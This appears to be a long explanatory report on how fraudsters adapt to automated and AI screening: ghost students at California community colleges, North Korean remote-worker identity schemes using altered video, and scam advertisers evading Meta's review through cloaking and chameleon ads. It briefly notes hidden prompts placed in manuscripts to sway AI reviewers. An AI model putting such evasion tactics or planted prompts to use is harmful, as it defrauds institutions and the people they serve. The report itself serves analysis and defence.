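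### The nearest recorded case of manipulation

There is no public record of an applicant manipulating an AI system that screens grant proposals. The complaints about CRANE concerned rejection without human review. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because few funders say whether they use AI to screen, and a funder that doesn't inspect submitted files wouldn't find hidden text. Researchers have hidden prompts in manuscripts, and many of the same people apply for grants.

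The closest precedent is US pandemic relief for small businesses, where speed and volume led the government to rely on automated checks. In October 2020 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) criticised the agency for dropping a rule that two people approve each disaster loan and for approving applications in batches with little vetting. In June 2023 the inspector general estimated that potentially fraudulent applicants had received more than $200 billion, about 17% of the money paid out under two loan programmes. The SBA disputed the method and put likely fraud at about $36 billion. The inspector general's estimate relied on signs such as shared IP addresses and bank accounts, which can have innocent explanations.

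Pandemic relief differed from research funding in ways that limit the comparison. Relief programmes checked identity and eligibility, and no language model had to judge an argument. Eligible applicants didn't have to outrank anyone and could receive money within weeks. A research proposal usually needs approval from a university, which normally receives the money, so a stolen identity is much less useful. The relief programmes show how much fraud can get through when an institution under pressure removes human checks, but they provide little evidence about whether a cleverly written proposal could mislead an AI reviewer.

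### Restricting AI or redesigning the system

NIH restricts AI use as well as the number of applications. It does not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicant's original ideas. If it detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, withhold future awards or terminate the grant. Its stated reasons are fairness, originality and the risk of plagiarism or invented citations.

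Rees and Wilsdon consider such bans impossible to enforce, and Rees argues that AI detectors produce a huge number of false positives. The ban is also hard to apply because the NIH notice doesn't define how much AI use is substantial. In the Northwestern data, even abstracts with clear signs of AI use typically had only an estimated 10% to 15% of sentences affected. These objections don't apply to the cap of six, because NIH can enforce it by counting applications.

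Rees and Wilsdon want funders to put less weight on the text and more on the applicant's track record, rather than police the text. They propose that AI build profiles of researchers and help to shortlist those whose record is consistent with their claims, so the AI would still be a gatekeeper, but with different inputs. This would be harder to rehearse against, because a track record takes years to build. But it would favour people who have already succeeded, a danger RoRI acknowledges, and give researchers another reason to inflate their publication lists.

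Distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, handles volume more directly because every new application brings a new reviewer. A UKRI pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. But applicants have an incentive to mark down rivals, so a funder would need to watch for unusually harsh scores.

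Research POP describes another proposed system, in which reviewers shortlist the leading applications and a lottery decides among them. Once an application is good enough to be shortlisted, further polishing doesn't improve its chances. But each additional shortlisted application gives the applicant another chance to win, so a lottery without a limit on applications would reward mass submission even more reliably than a noisy panel does.

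## False identities in admissions and hiring

NIH can limit each investigator to six applications a year because universities employ the investigators and vouch for them. Community colleges have much less evidence of who their applicants are. They generally admit anyone who meets basic requirements, many charge nothing to apply, and online students may never visit campus. Employers filling remote jobs have a similar problem because they only meet the person on a screen. Colleges and companies have repeatedly recorded fraudsters responding to a new check by trying a different method.

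### Lane Community College, 2022 to 2024

Lane Community College in rural Oregon has roughly 5,000 students. When it launched a simpler application process in autumn 2022, it received about 1,000 applications that weekend, according to *Colleges have a new worry* (Gerut, 2025). Hundreds of them had similar area codes, phone numbers and email addresses. Dawn Whiting, who manages enrolment at Lane, disabled all of the roughly 1,000 student email addresses, and the college began to ask for more proof of identity.

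By summer 2023, ghost students were filling seats in courses with no prerequisites, which require no record of earlier study. Lane then introduced a $25 application deposit, despite its belief that a community college should have no barriers to entry.

In summer 2024, about 300 applications arrived at the same time, and Lane dropped all the applicants from classes. A year later, Lane was considering hiring an AI firm because its staff know how to advise students but are not security specialists.

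The 2024 wave was less than a third the size of the first, so the deposit and identity checks may have deterred some fraudsters, though two waves are too few to be sure. It is also unclear whether the 300 applicants paid the deposit, or with whose money. Three hundred deposits would come to $7,500, about the most one person could receive that academic year from a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for low-income students. A ring could therefore recover the cost with one or two successes.

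Lane's staff describe a single opponent that kept changing its approach, but different rings arriving each year would have left much the same record. Either way, fraudsters could evade the college's first defence, which relied on shared contact details, by varying those details. They were still easy to spot in 2024 because they all applied at once.

### How much of California's demand is fake

California's 116 community colleges are a much bigger target, and nearly all their students apply through a shared portal, CCCApply. Most estimates of the fraud come from the Chancellor's Office, which oversees the system. CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid*, from May 2026, gives several of these estimates, and Government Technology's *Ghost Students Pose 'Agonizing' Problem for Colleges* has the figure for all of 2024. Star Tribune's *Ghost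 students* attributes another widely repeated number to the San Francisco Chronicle. N2N Services, which sells the fraud-detection software LightLeap to many of the colleges, publishes its own estimates.

| Period | Share of applications judged fraudulent | Who made the estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 20% | Chancellor's Office | CalMatters |
| About a year, estimated in 2023 | Nearly 20%, or 460,000 | San Francisco Chronicle | Star Tribune |
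| January 2024 | About 25% | Chancellor's Office | CalMatters |
| All of 2024 | 31.4% | Chancellor's Office | Government Technology |
| Spring 2025 | 34% | Chancellor's Office | CalMatters |
| Summer 2025 | About 26% of 1.2 million, at 75 colleges | N2N Services | Gerut |

The rise from 20% to 34% probably overstates the growth in fraud. Chris Ferguson, a finance executive at the Chancellor's Office, told CalMatters (2025) that colleges had likely become better at detecting it, which would push up the reported numbers. The office also counts as fraud any application from someone who doesn't intend to attend, including people who only want a college email address and never ask for aid.

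N2N's figures cover only its own customers and vary widely. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the software had flagged 79,016 of more than half a million applications, or less than 16%. A month later the company's founder, Kiran Kodithala, gave the 26% in the table. For colleges outside California, he gave Gerut both "about one in five" and a range of 8% to 15%. Some of the variation may reflect different groups of colleges, but a buyer should not treat any of these numbers as a base rate for its own applicants.

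Individual districts can be far from the average. Los Rios, the Sacramento district, suspected that 64% of its applications from January to March 2025 were fraudulent, even after the state portal had filtered them. In spring 2026 it flagged about 12%. A district spokesman partly credited better filtering by the portal, so the share could have fallen even if fraudsters were trying just as often.

These base rates make a flag much more trustworthy than in résumé screening. In the earlier example, 31% of the detector's flags were correct when 1% of résumés were manipulated. With the same detector, about 95% of flags would be correct at California's 2024 rate and 86% at a rate of 12%. A college that drives fraudsters away should therefore expect a larger share of its flags to fall on real students.

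### How much money gets through

Most fake applicants never receive any aid. The Chancellor's Office estimated that fraudsters obtained 0.21% of the aid paid out in 2024. The State of California reports $3.56 billion in total aid that year, which would make the loss about $7.5 million. Later reports give higher figures for 2024. EdSource reports more than $11 million, and ABC7's *'Ghost student' scammers are using AI to steal financial aid* reports $13 million. The totals may cover different kinds of aid, but late discovery is another likely reason for the difference, because a college can take months to realise that a student was fake.

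Losses from early 2025 illustrate the delay. In April 2025, CalMatters reported that colleges had lost a little over $3.7 million so far that year. By May 2026, the count for January to March 2025 alone had reached about $6.5 million. For the same three months of 2026, colleges had reported losing about $1.8 million, over 70% less. If that figure also grows by three-quarters as more cases come to light, it will reach a little over $3 million, about half the 2025 loss.

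The improvement is probably real, though smaller than it first appears. *Inside California community colleges’ persistent struggle to stamp out financial aid fraud* (Burke and Willis, 2026) reports losses of about $500,000 a month since summer 2025, when many colleges adopted AI detection, but just under $700,000 in March 2026. It also reports total losses of more than $30 million since 2024.

### The three-stage AI check

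In February 2024, the Foothill-De Anza district paid N2N $56,250 for LightLeap, software meant to predict which classes students would take. When fake enrolments surged, the district's staff trained the model to recognise them, using records from their two colleges. According to EdSource, about 80 colleges were using it or about to start by September 2025.

The software scores each student at three stages. When someone applies, it checks the device, its time zone, and whether the phone number or email address matches that of an applicant at another college. When they register, it can also examine their choice of courses. It scores them for the last time when they apply for financial aid, before the college pays out any money.

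Course choices could already help staff spot suspicious enrolments. In summer 2023, staff at Golden West College saw that classes near the top of the alphabet, such as accounting and business, were filling up while others had space. One student had enrolled in both accounting and jewellery-making. But staff who review records one at a time can easily miss a pattern that runs across several colleges.

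The three stages are likely to miss many of the same ghost students, because someone who has stolen a real person's details and picks a sensible set of courses could look genuine at every stage. If the stages were independent and each caught 70% of the ghost students that reached it, fewer than 3% would get past all three. With overlapping misses, the true share is probably higher.

College officials told EdSource that the software catches twice as many fraudsters as human staff, and some campuses estimate that they now detect more than 90%. Meridith Randall, Golden West's president, estimates that it has eliminated 96% of fraud there. All of these claims depend on the total number of fraudsters, which nobody knows because colleges have no record of the ones they missed. Randall also said that instructors used to identify 10 to 15 fake students in some classes and now find two or three at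 most. This drop of roughly 70% to 87% is more directly observable than the 96%, but it also leaves out any ghost student who fools the instructor.

False alarms are even harder to measure. In its first round, Foothill-De Anza dropped about 1,000 suspected fraudsters and heard from no one who said they were real. If every wrongly dropped student would have complained, this would be strong evidence that the error rate was below about 0.3%. But some may have given up or gone elsewhere, and if only one in ten would have complained, the rate could be as high as 3%, or 30 real students. Contacting a random sample of dropped applicants would give a better estimate than waiting for complaints.

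It's also hard to say how much of the fall in losses is due to AI. Colleges adopted the software at about the same time as the federal government introduced new identity rules and politicians began to press for action. The Los Rios spokesman said no single change could explain the improvement.

### From false addresses to real people

Fraudsters in California have changed methods several times. According to Randall, Golden West's staff used to look for addresses that did not exist, until fraudsters started using real ones. Merced College saw a similar change in IP addresses, which give a device's rough location. Gerut (2025), in *‘Ghost’ students are hijacking millions from colleges*, reports that fake local applicants at first had foreign IP addresses. A few semesters later the IP addresses were local, but some led to an abandoned building or the middle of a lake.

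Fraudsters then began using real people's details. The Los Angeles district's deputy chancellor, Nicole Albo-Lopez, told CalMatters that many fraudulent applications now have genuine names, birth dates and addresses, probably leaked or stolen. Checks that only confirm that a person exists can't catch these applications. Some victims learned that a fraudster had enrolled them at College of the Canyons only when a collection agency contacted them about unpaid tuition.

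After colleges adopted AI screening, fraudsters looked for groups that faced weaker checks. Burke and Willis describe two examples in an article republished by Local News Matters. The college system's main identity service, ID.me, only accepts people aged 18 or over, so some fraudsters claimed to be younger. The Los Angeles district let homeless students apply without an address, and soon received applications from thousands of people who said they were homeless. Removing either exception would have hurt the students it was meant to help.

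Other fraudsters avoided the application stage by taking over former students' accounts, sometimes after calling the college's help desk and pretending to be them. A slower method was to enrol in one or two classes, complete them, and return the next term with a full course load, which brings more aid. By then the fraudster has a genuine academic record, so a check only on new applicants would come too early.

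Some people enrol only to learn how a course works. *Fraud Frequently Asked Questions*, from the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, calls them "fraud scouts". They do not request aid, but collect class materials and information from other students, which a fraud ring can use in later attempts. Because this probing causes no loss, figures on stolen aid leave it out.

The state's latest response is to verify every applicant's identity. *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification* (Ferguson, Hadsell and Hayward, 2026) told colleges that from 11 August 2026 the portal would hold each application until the applicant had proved their identity online, in person or through another approved route. Under-18s can be verified with data from trusted organisations such as the state education department. The portal also now requires a second login step, which should make it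 harder to take over an account with a stolen password.

The problem has continued. In November 2026, *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction* (O'Connor and McWhinney, 2026) reported that a college district near San Diego had moved some online classes onto campus because of a suspected fraud ring and was working with law enforcement. It isn't clear whether the fake students had passed the new identity check, enrolled before it began, or taken over existing accounts.

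### National figures and independent evidence

Federal figures are larger but no easier to reconcile. In June 2025 the Department of Education said it had found nearly 150,000 suspect identities on aid forms and $90 million paid to ineligible students, including $30 million in the names of dead people. In 2026 it said a new identity-check policy had prevented more than $171 million of fraud in California. Jory Hadsell, who leads technology initiatives at the Chancellor's Office, told CalMatters that the policy had made no difference there because most colleges were already doing what it required. Kodithala said there was "no basis" for the department's number and estimated that his own company had prevented $34 million of fraud. Both prevention figures depend on assumptions about how much fraud would have happened otherwise.

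In ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026), an FBI official says the bureau knows of 830,000 fraudulent student aid accounts and more than $130 million stolen. The average is about $157 per account, far less than a typical award, so most of the accounts probably received nothing. The first charges in the FBI's national operation came on 29 October 2026, against five people accused of taking a combined $2.9 million. ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026) reports that they allegedly worked with people abroad. In one case, the tip came from the defendant's roommate, whom the defendant had allegedly tried to recruit. The defendant has pleaded not guilty.

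Independent audits have only begun to appear. Utah's legislative auditors published *Enrollment Fraud in Higher Education* (2026) in June. According to Deseret News (2026), the state's colleges reported paying $834,000 to suspected fraudulent applicants and spending more than 15,000 hours on the problem from 2025 to 2026, equivalent to about seven people working full time for a year. Although the auditors are independent, these figures came from the colleges. The California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* sets out a more ambitious plan to count fictitious students for each year since 2020 and compare them with total enrolment. Those counts would be a better basis for judging the AI checks than anything the colleges or their vendors have published.

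### North Korean workers and borrowed identities

Security experts told Gerut that fraudsters also use student identities to apply for jobs, where a college email address ending in .edu makes them look more credible. North Korea runs the best-known hiring campaign. It sends skilled IT workers to find remote jobs abroad, mainly in software, and takes much of their pay to fund its government, which is under international sanctions.

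A persona can be almost entirely invented. In April 2025, Google's threat researchers described one North Korean worker who had used at least 12 personas in Europe and the United States, some of which served as references for others. An invented persona gets past an employer who only reads the résumé and calls the numbers on it, but it is more likely to fail a background check because it has no history to find.

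Fraudsters can pass background checks by using stolen identities. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which sells security training, revealed that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer. The background check found no problems because the identity belonged to a real American. The applicant had also used AI to alter a stock photograph and had completed four video interviews. The company noticed a problem only when the new employee's laptop began to load malware.

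The methods overlap in time. US agencies were already warning about stolen documents in May 2022, and invented personas were still in use years later. But the more recent methods use more of a real person's identity and history. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, wrote in December 2025 that operatives were impersonating real software engineers, taking over dormant LinkedIn accounts and paying other people for access to theirs. A hijacked account comes with years of connections and posts, which would be hard to build quickly on a new one.

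Some people rent out their identity. According to the Justice Department, a Maryland man who pleaded guilty in 2025 used his own name and false claims about his education and experience to get jobs at 13 US companies, while someone in China did much of the work. The companies paid him more than $970,000 over about three years. A background check would confirm that the person exists and has agreed to take the job.

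The employer's laptop also has to be in a plausible location, so helpers in the United States run "laptop farms", where they keep company computers switched on for workers abroad to control remotely. An Arizona woman who ran one was sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. The Justice Department said her scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million.

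That is about $250,000 per stolen identity, compared with $157 per fraudulent student aid account. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from a successful scheme and the second includes many failures. But the gap helps explain why ghost-student rings rely on volume, while hiring impostors can justify helpers, equipment and several rounds of interviews for each job.

### Amazon's record

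Amazon has published some of the most specific company figures. Schmidt wrote that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives from joining since April 2024, and that applications it linked to North Korea had grown by an average of 27% per quarter in 2025. At that rate, applications in the fourth quarter of a year would be about double those in the first.

The growth figure covers only applications that Amazon detected, so better detection could explain some of the growth. Amazon calls the 1,800 people "suspected" operatives and has not said how many it later confirmed. Its screening combines AI with human checks, and the AI looks for links to nearly 200 institutions that the company considers high-risk. Some honest people must have studied or worked at those institutions, and outsiders cannot calculate the system's precision without knowing how many of them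 Amazon turned away.

Schmidt also said that these applicants first claimed degrees from East Asian universities, then from universities in US states without an income tax, and more recently from universities in California and New York. A rule based on the earlier universities would have become less useful with each change.

At least one impostor passed the hiring checks for a job at Amazon and was caught because the company kept monitoring after the job began. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that a contractor had hired the worker, a systems administrator supposedly based in the United States. Security staff noticed that the worker's keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to reach the company, when a US-based worker's should take only tens of milliseconds. The laptop was in Arizona, but someone overseas was controlling it. Delayed keystrokes alone would be weak evidence, since a poor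 internet connection can also cause them.

Companies that sell protection have published more alarming numbers. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in 2025 that one North Korean group had infiltrated more than 320 companies in 12 months, an increase of 220%. CrowdStrike has access to attack data that few others can see, but it also sells defenses against such attacks, and the increase may partly reflect more investigations. The research firm Gartner predicted that one in four candidate profiles will be fake by 2028, but articles sometimes cite this forecast as if it described the present. In the same announcement, Gartner reported that 6% of 3,000 candidates admitted to interview fraud, either by posing as someone else or by having someone pose as them. That figure doesn't measure fraud by state-backed groups, because it would include an ordinary applicant who asked a more skilled friend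 to take a technical interview.

### Stand-ins and altered video at interview

In June 2022 the FBI warned of complaints about applicants who used stolen identities and altered video or audio in interviews for remote jobs. In some interviews, the lip movements did not match the speech. Employers often expect a video call to expose an impostor.

Altering one's face on live video has become much easier. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a colleague with no experience in altered video needed only 70 minutes and an ordinary older computer to create a face that could be used in a live interview. This does not show that the method is common. In June 2025, Microsoft said it had seen North Korean workers use AI to improve photographs and experiment with voice-changing software, but had not yet seen them combine altered voice and video in interviews.

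Colleges have the same problem. When software flags an applicant, many California colleges ask the person to appear on Zoom with identification. Hadsell told Burke and Willis that some fraudsters have used software to place another face over their own. Colleges catch many of them, but officials believe some get through. In San Diego, an applicant's face matched a valid-looking ID, and staff became suspicious only because the person's logins jumped between Nairobi and Virginia.

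A stand-in does not need any of this technology. The Maryland man could show an interviewer his own driving licence and passport, and his face would match both. The interviewer could confirm who he was, but not who would do the work, so no single identity check on the day of hiring can catch the substitution. An employer has to compare the person interviewed with the person who later attends meetings, and ideally ask that person to discuss work they have supposedly done.

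### Nights, weekends and reusable accounts

Ghost-student attacks often come when few staff are at work. Lane's first wave arrived over a weekend. Professors at Chaffey College in California went to bed with no students registered for a class and woke to find it full, with a long waiting list. At Chaffey, 50 applications have arrived within two seconds, and one person has taken all 36 seats in a class within a minute. Laqwacia Simpkins, whose company sells identity checks to colleges, told Gerut that fraudsters also favour holidays and enrolment deadlines.

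Honest applicants also rush to meet deadlines, and people with jobs often apply at night, so timing is best used to decide when to slow down automatic approvals. If a college holds unusual bursts of applications until staff return, a fraud ring gains nothing by applying at midnight, and a real student loses a day at most. Timing has mattered less in hiring, since an impostor has to attend interviews during working hours. Impostors there benefit more from distance and from having a contractor or helper as a go-between with the employer.

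Even if a ghost student never receives aid, the fraudster can still use the college email address to get student discounts and cloud storage. Simpkins's co-founder, Maurice Simpkins, told Gerut that fraudsters had used such an address to order computers and have them sent overseas. They have also used graduates' old college addresses to enrol at other institutions. An account that a college regards as a minor loss can therefore help a fraudster pass another institution's checks, just as a hijacked LinkedIn profile can help one pass an employer's. This made Lane's decision to disable all the email addresses after the first attack sensible, although the college could not then use them to reach any real students caught up in the group.

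Defenders in both fields also say that attackers keep changing tactics. Craig Munson, who runs information security at Minnesota's state colleges, told Gerut that attackers tend to switch methods about every six months. This is his impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that a college that reviews its rules once a year will spend much of the time looking for an old method. Frequent switching is also a reason to keep the details of current checks private, as several colleges told Gerut they do. The checks that have held up better rely on something hard to change, such as physical presence or a record held by another institution. More general warning signs help too, but they also produce false alarms.

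### What added checks cost honest applicants

An application fee can deter real students more than fraud rings. A ring with thousands of identities pays far more in total than one student, but it also stands to gain more. If a successful fake student brings in $3,000, a ring that pays $25 per application breaks even when one in 120 succeeds. A real student who can't spare $25, or has no bank card, may not apply at all. Kodithala and Munson both add that a fee attracts people with stolen credit cards, so the ring may not be spending its own money.

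Kodithala says fraud rates vary widely both with and without fees, but he sells an alternative. Minnesota could provide better evidence, because seven of its state-run community and technical colleges charge an application fee and 19 do not. Comparing their fraud rates before and after each college set its policy would be more informative than Lane's single case. California considered a fee of up to $10 but had dropped the idea by May 2026 because fraud was falling without one.

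Identity checks also burden legitimate applicants, especially those who lack a suitable phone or standard documents, or who have recently changed address. Ferguson and colleagues told Californian colleges to keep an in-person route open and to help anyone who cannot complete the online check. They also stressed that the check does not establish immigration status, which matters because an undocumented student may see a request for identification as a threat. Bay de Noc Community College in Michigan, which has about 2,000 students, asks only applicants it finds suspicious to confirm their identity, through a notary or a visit. A district with tens of thousands of suspicious applications could not handle them by hand in this way.

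Errors also add up across stages. If each of three independent checks wrongly stopped 2% of honest students, about 6% would face at least one challenge. How quickly a college clears these students matters as much as how often it flags them, because a five-minute challenge is only a nuisance but a two-week one can make a student lose their place in a class.

Doing nothing also harms honest students. At Santiago Canyon College, ghost students filled classes and waiting lists until the college removed more than 10,000 enrolments. Robin Pugh, who teaches real estate at City College of San Francisco, normally drops three to five of her 40 students because they never start the course. In spring 2025 she dropped 11, after phoning and emailing to find out whether they were fake or just overwhelmed. She told the news site SFGATE, in a story republished by Government Technology, that the task was "pretty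 agonizing" because she did not want to remove a real person.

Employers can leave some identity checks until a later stage by interviewing finalists in person or having new staff collect their laptops from an office. This is much cheaper than bringing in every applicant, and someone overseas would struggle to comply. But it burdens disabled candidates and those who live far away, who may have applied because the job was remote. Similarly, Grossmont-Cuyamaca's decision to move online classes onto campus stops a ghost student in Nairobi but also shuts out a local parent who can only study after the children are asleep.

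## Fast feedback in content and advertising moderation

Unlike a college, which can move a class onto campus, a platform that sells advertising worldwide never meets most of its customers. Reuters's investigation of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found that in 2025 most ads on those platforms required only a user account, with an email address or phone number and a name and birthdate that the user typed in. The stories, which draw on internal company documents, appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

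Horwitz tested the system in November 2025 with ads that asked whether people wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Resellers set up each advertising account within hours for $30 or less. The first ads went live within 20 minutes. At that speed, the seven halving steps would take an advertiser less than two and a half hours, compared with seven years for a college applicant.

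After four days, more than three dozen people had responded to the ads. A real fraudster could have made money from these people even if Meta had removed the ads on the fifth day. People also reword ordinary posts after a moderation system blocks them, a behaviour that *EvoHarmBench* (August 2026) examines.

### From a harmless trial to a new account

Suppose a fraudster wants to promote a fake investment. They first submit a harmless ad for running shoes, which passes review. They then replace the shoes with an invented endorsement from a politician. When users complain, the platform removes the ad and closes the account. The fraudster starts again under another name, now knowing how long the ad stayed up.

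*The Hidden Game*, which the Canadian research group Social Media Lab published days before the country's April 2025 election, describes an ad with six rotating images, four of running shoes and two of well-known politicians. Meta's public Ad Library listed the ad as active since 14 March, but it had run for only 22 hours, or roughly 2% of that time. The researchers call this a "chameleon ad". They think such advertisers pause a campaign and restore the original image so that a moderator following up on a complaint will see only the shoes.

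Honest advertisers also rotate images and pause campaigns, so doing either is weak evidence of fraud. Meta's own software, for example, offered Horwitz ten AI-generated variants of his ad and suggested that he approve them all. An ad that alternates between shoes and a politician is much harder to explain innocently, so a platform could send an ad back to review whenever its subject changes.

A single ad doesn't show how common the method is, and outsiders would struggle to find out. According to Social Media Lab, Meta often deletes a scammer's whole page along with the ads, and its ad library does not archive ordinary commercial ads. The researchers had to rely on their own screenshots.

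Replacement accounts let one advertiser keep running ads for years. The Next Web (2026) reports that the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, a "nudify" app that uses AI to make fake nude images of real people, ran more than 87,000 ads across at least 135 Facebook pages. Meta said it had been acting against the company since 2023, and sued it in June 2025.

Some suppliers seem to produce accounts in bulk for others to use. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes more than 575,000 idle Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. Meta believes the supplier was letting them age so that they would look more legitimate in later scams. Idle accounts give a detector no behaviour to examine, but software had apparently generated these accounts' Hindi names, and some were unpronounceable strings of consonants. A supplier who reads Hindi could easily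 avoid this mistake.

Fraudsters replace websites in the same way. In Taiwan, Meta blocked more than 10,000 web addresses that imitated the parcel-delivery pages of convenience stores. The operators registered slightly different addresses as quickly as Meta blocked the old ones. Meta then began comparing newly registered addresses with the names of the imitated brands and could block some before anyone had used them on its platforms, so the fraudsters never got to try those addresses there.

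### Cloaking

A chameleon ad changes over time, while cloaking shows different people different pages at the same moment. Most scam ads link to a website that the advertiser controls, and software on that site can show the platform's reviewer a harmless page and show ordinary users the scam.

A more accurate AI reviewer does not solve this problem. If it receives a page that looks like a genuine shop, it will approve the ad, which is the correct judgment of that page. A human moderator who opens the link from the platform's own network may get the same harmless page. As with hidden text in a résumé, the defender has to compare two versions, in this case the page reviewers receive and the page users receive.

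A platform can compare the page its reviewer received with the page an ordinary visitor gets, or the page at approval with the page a few days later. It can also check whether the ad matches the site its link finally leads to. Honest websites often vary their pages too, because they adapt to a visitor's language, country or device. A price in euros instead of dollars means little, but a site that shows some visitors a shop and others an investment scheme is a strong warning sign.

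Complaints are useful because the people who make them have seen the real page. Meta tracks scam reports per million ad views because, according to its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026), this measure stays more reliable than others when scammers change tactics. But Meta acknowledges that users underreport scams. Some victims, such as people who donate to a fake animal rescue, never discover the fraud because they expect nothing in return.

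### Lawsuits and warnings

On 26 February 2026, Meta sued over cloaking (PPC Land, *Meta sues scam advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam*). Meta (2026) accuses an advertiser in Vietnam of using the technique to get ads past review. The ads allegedly offered large discounts on brands such as Longchamp for completing a survey. Customers who entered their card details never received the goods and faced recurring charges.

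Three other lawsuits, against advertisers in Brazil and China, concern fake endorsements by celebrities or a prominent doctor. Meta says one of the Brazilian groups also sold courses that taught its methods.

Meta also sent cease-and-desist letters to eight consultants, all former official partners, who had offered to restore banned accounts or rent out trusted ones. Stopping one of these consultants could matter more than banning one advertiser because a consultant, like an admissions adviser, learns from every client's rejections.

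Meta says its latest AI tools help it detect cloaked ads and reject them faster. Its announcement gives no figures for how much cloaking the tools catch or how many honest advertisers they flag, so readers can't tell how well they work.

Meta's CrushAI lawsuit provides some evidence about deterrence. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* reports that Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found 4,215 ads for 15 nudify services in roughly the three months after Meta sued. Many of the ads may have come from other companies, so the lawsuit could have deterred its target without deterring them.

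Arrests are harder for a scam operation to recover from than closed accounts, but they are much rarer. A joint operation in May 2026 involving US and Thai law enforcement contributed to 63 arrests, while Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups, or about 22,000 for every arrest.

### How campaigns changed under pressure

Meta's threat reports contain several examples of scammers who appear to have adapted to its defenses. In one case, the company built a system to protect the images of public figures, and user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. Meta says scammers then increasingly posed as local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers. A platform can't easily keep reference photographs of every local doctor, and victims have a harder time checking who these people are.

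Other groups used a slower version of the harmless trial. A network based in France and Spain, probably working for Russian clients, paid for patriotic ads with no political content. Once it had an audience, it posted political material to its followers for free, which avoided Meta's rules on political advertising. It spent about $21,400 on ads, and its pages had about 184,200 followers. Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network used pages that had posted real news for months. It renamed them all at the same time, which is unusual, so platforms could look for it.

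The record of Doppelganger, a covert Russian influence campaign, is harder to interpret. By late 2024 the campaign was submitting large numbers of crude ads, which Meta says it usually blocked before anyone saw them. The campaign stopped in late January 2026, returned in March with the same tactics but a new target, Hungary, and went back to France and Germany in late May. The organisations behind it also started smaller campaigns under invented news brands. One used redirects and geofencing, which limits a page to visitors in chosen places.

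Meta says years of pressure from defenders caused the move to smaller campaigns. That is plausible, but the election is a simpler explanation for the interest in Hungary. Nobody outside the operation knows why it paused. Meta's reports also cover only the networks it found, so they may leave out the most successful adaptations.

### Adaptive criminals or tolerated customers

Meta says it faces skilled criminals who keep changing their methods. In *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), it argues that it has no reason to tolerate scams, because users and legitimate advertisers dislike them. Its main evidence is the scale of its enforcement. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

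The 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it doesn't measure recall, which is the share of all scam ads on its platforms that Meta caught. The other 8%, more than 12 million ads, stayed up until someone complained. Meta told Reuters in 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The drop could reflect fewer scams, but people may also stop reporting when nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

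Critics argue that Meta leaves detectable scams running because they bring in money. Consumer Federation of America (2026) made this case in an April complaint. Santa Clara County, California, sued in May, and *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), from BLB&G, a law firm on the county's side, accuses Meta of deliberately weakening its safeguards. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*, Meta replies that the allegations "misrepresent the reality of our work". The federation's complaint relies partly on the documents that Reuters obtained, so it does not independently confirm them.

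Meta disputes how Reuters interpreted several of those documents:

| What Reuters reported | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads |
| In early 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
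| Meta's leaders decided to vet advertisers more strictly only when regulators were about to act | This is not company policy |
| Meta disbanded a team that had sharply reduced banned ads from China | The team was always temporary, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted stronger efforts everywhere |

The Chinese case comes closest to an experiment. In the second half of 2024, Meta's specialist team cut the share of its Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen back to 16%. The rebound is strong evidence that Meta's own choices affected how much fraud got through, because Meta had already halved the share with the tools it had. Scammers may also have adapted during those months.

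Documents show that in May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. One employee said Meta would not punish the large Chinese agencies that controlled many of these accounts because "the revenue impact is too high". The staff proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the ads, and predicted that the advertisers would soon move to other accounts. Meta told Reuters that these numbers weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

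### Repeat offenders

The investigative news site Indicator has tested how well Meta recognises advertisers it should already know. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 ads that had appeared since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but 5,909 of the 11,336 (52%) promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had previously documented and shared with Meta.

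A platform can match a web address against a list of known offenders without advanced AI. Meta replied that criminals were adapting their tactics, but that better explains the other 48% of the ads. In Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM*, Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, says the ads her group found "made no effort to mask the images". Several of those ads linked to nudify apps.

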